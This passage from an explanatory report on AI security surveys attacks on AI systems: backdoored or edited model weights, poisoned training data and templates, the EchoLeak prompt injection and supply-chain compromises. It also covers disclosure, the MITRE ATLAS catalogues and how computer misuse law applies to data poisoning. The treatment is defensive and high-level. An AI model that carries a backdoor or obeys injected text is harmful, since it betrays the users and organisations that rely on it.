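The two views are more compatible than they sound. The NCSC published David C's post and helped write the joint guidance. If a model can't reliably refuse an attacker, the company has to rely on the ordinary controls around it. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC repeated this advice in August 2026, calling for sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls for agents. Comiter also accepted that conventional security helps, because attackers often have to break into a network to steal a dataset or change a model. Lohn expected the best protection to come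 from the whole system. For example, a car that misreads a doctored stop sign can still brake if its laser detects crossing traffic.

The agencies also concede that agents are harder to secure than traditional systems, and recommend using them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Few security experts would restrict an ordinary database this way. Ordinary security controls also do little against an attacker who poisons a malware classifier by uploading harmless, correctly labelled programs, because that attacker never exceeds any permission.

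### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the cases by what mainly made each attack possible. "Altered learning" includes direct edits to weights, because such edits change what the model has learned.

| Case | Main type | What made it possible | Ordinary measure that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited face model | Altered learning | A change to the last layer's weights | Compare the file with the original developer's copy |
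| Poisoned face login | Altered learning | Automatic updates to the stored template | Ask for a PIN before each update |
| Poisoned malware classifier | Altered learning | Training on strangers' files | Limit how much each source contributes |
| Model with data traps | Altered learning | Weights that store private records | Download only from a trusted developer |
| Planted training data | Altered learning | False examples that expose real ones | Limit contributors and queries |
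| EchoLeak | Manipulated but unaltered model | Outside text mixed with instructions | Block the ways data can leave |
| Poisoned chat templates | Manipulated but unaltered model | Text added before the model reads a message | Review the template |
| Instagram takeovers | Conventional compromise | A missing check on an email address | Send codes only to the address on file |
| Fake Llama model with malicious code | Conventional compromise | Permission to run a stranger's code | Refuse unreviewed code |
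| Amazon Q | Conventional compromise | A token with too many permissions | Narrow the token |
| Nx | Conventional compromise | A stolen publishing token | Protect the build process |
| Binance | Conventional compromise | A fake interview and broad permissions | Isolate test code and narrow permissions |

Several cases could go in more than one group. The Nx attackers got in by conventional means and then manipulated unaltered AI tools. Mir2k's files combined a poisoned template with an ordinary trojan. In the poisoned face login, the recognition model's weights never change, but the system ends up with a false record of its user. The Instagram attack would belong with EchoLeak if Meta had relied on the model to confirm who owned an account.

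All the attacks listed under altered learning come from laboratories, while the conventional compromises are real incidents. Criminals may prefer methods that are cheaper and more reliable. But victims notice conventional thefts more easily, because money disappears or owners lose their accounts. A backdoor can go unnoticed even after someone has used it, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist.

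### Vulnerability numbers and disclosure

The security industry gives publicly known flaws CVE numbers so that people can refer to the same flaw and look up which products or versions have it. This worked for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) and the altered Amazon Q extension because each was a specific problem that the product's owner could correct. But EchoLeak's number covers a leak in Copilot, not prompt injection in general. An entry for prompt injection would have to list almost every product that passes outside text to a language model, and it couldn't list a fixed version.

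Investigators can publish the SHA-256 hash of a tampered model file so that users can check their own copies against it. But if 500 companies fine-tune the model, they produce 500 files with different hashes, and some may still contain the backdoor. Each company would need a record of the base model it started from to know that it should investigate, and even then the record wouldn't show whether the backdoor survived fine-tuning.

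Disclosure is also harder. Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the vendor privately and wait, often for 90 days, so that users can install a patch before attackers learn the details. Comiter points out that attacks on AI exploit weaknesses that are already known but have no known remedy. Delaying disclosure achieves less when there is no patch to wait for.

Comiter argues that a government then has less reason to report such weaknesses instead of exploiting them. That may follow for a weakness that all models share, but not for a backdoor in one model. The model's users may not know about the backdoor, and they can remove the danger by replacing the model. Publishing the trigger would help them test their copies but also let anyone exploit the copies still in use. Researchers could reduce this risk by announcing the affected model first and the trigger later.

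### MITRE's catalogues of attacks

A list of attack methods can be useful even when there is no patch. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue called ATT&CK, which sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics and techniques. A tactic is a goal at some stage of an attack, such as getting into a network, and a technique is a way to achieve it. MITRE's ATLAS does the same for attacks on systems that use AI.

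ATLAS began largely as an extension of the older ATT&CK catalogue. According to MITRE ATLAS's *October 2021* (2021), 14 of its 16 tactics at that time came from ATT&CK. It had 30 techniques then and 66 in September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a joint project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase has contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. The project also expanded ATLAS's coverage of agents, and NIST has added an index of attacks on agents to its draft taxonomy.

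Since September 2025, ATLAS has also labelled techniques by the evidence behind them. "Feasible" means a technique has worked in research, and weight surgery and data traps would fit that label on the evidence so far. Companies can use the labels to deal first with techniques that have worked outside the laboratory.

The ATLAS catalogue can also show where one defence would stop several attacks. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped attacks on the open-source agent OpenClaw to ATLAS and looked for techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of these techniques could be more practical than trying to make the model resist every malicious message.

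The two catalogues are becoming less distinct. On October 13, 2026, MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK, which has new AI-focused techniques in its main section on company networks (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026). They include prompt injection and data theft through AI agents (三村, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, 2026). This supports the six agencies' point that security teams can't keep AI attacks separate from the rest of their work.

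### Who has to act when a base model is at fault

When a software library has a bug, its developers release a corrected version, and companies that use the library can often install it without changing their own code. A corrected base model takes more work to adopt. If a bank fine-tuned the old model, its changes are in the old weights, so it has to repeat the fine-tuning and testing on the new model. If it used LoRA, the small matrices it trained were fitted to the old weights and may not work well with the new ones.

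Responsibility for repairs is also divided. The original developer can retrain the base model, and a site like Hugging Face can withdraw the file, but neither can change copies on other companies' computers. The bank can stop using its copy or limit what the model is allowed to do. If the developer planted the flaw, as in Zhang and colleagues' attack, the bank can't expect that developer to repair it. A hosted service is simpler to repair because the provider can fix it for everyone at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, but customers can't fix it themselves.

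Comiter warned that shared models create a "monoculture". A specialist supplier can spend more on security than any one of its customers could, but one successful attack affects all of them. Comiter was especially worried about police forces, which often buy finished systems from private companies and are too small to demand strong protection. A backdoor in a widely used face recognition model could hide the same person from many forces.

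Comiter proposed that organisations assess whether an AI system is suitable before adopting it, by weighing its value, how easy it is to attack, the harm an attack could do, what would be lost by not using it, and the alternatives. A filter for extremist posts would pass, because an attack would at worst leave the social network with no working filter. An attack on a face login for bank accounts could do more harm, so a bank would have good reason to require a second proof of identity.

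### Computer misuse law and data poisoning

Computer misuse laws mostly target people who break into computers or damage them. An attacker who breaks into a bank's network to edit its face recognition model clearly commits an offence. It is less clear whether these laws cover someone who poisons a public dataset, since they may never touch the victim's computers, or someone who uploads malicious samples to an antivirus company, since the company may have invited uploads.

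In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits certain kinds of access without permission. The Supreme Court narrowed part of it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that people don't exceed their authorised access merely by using it for an improper purpose. Uploading a poisoned file through a public form is therefore difficult to prosecute as illegal access. A better fit is the separate offence of knowingly sending a program, information, code or command and so intentionally causing damage without authorisation. Damage includes harm to the integrity of data or a program, so a backdoor could qualify. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the attacker meant to cause the damage and that the poisoned data caused it, which could be hard when investigators can't trace the model's behaviour to particular examples.

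Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a program or the reliability of data. An attacker who submits corrupted training data could argue that the company had agreed to receive files from anyone. An English court rejected a similar argument in *DPP v Lennon* (2006), where a teenager had flooded a former employer's server with millions of emails. The court held that a company's implied consent to receive email doesn't extend to messages sent to disrupt its system. A court could apply the same reasoning to training data sent to corrupt a model, but the disruption may be less obvious than in an email flood because a poisoned model may work normally for almost everyone.

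Membership inference is harder to fit into either law. An attacker who only sends questions to a public chatbot uses it much as any customer would and damages nothing. If the answers reveal that a person was in a medical study, data protection law may give that person a better remedy than computer misuse law, but they would first have to find out about the attack.
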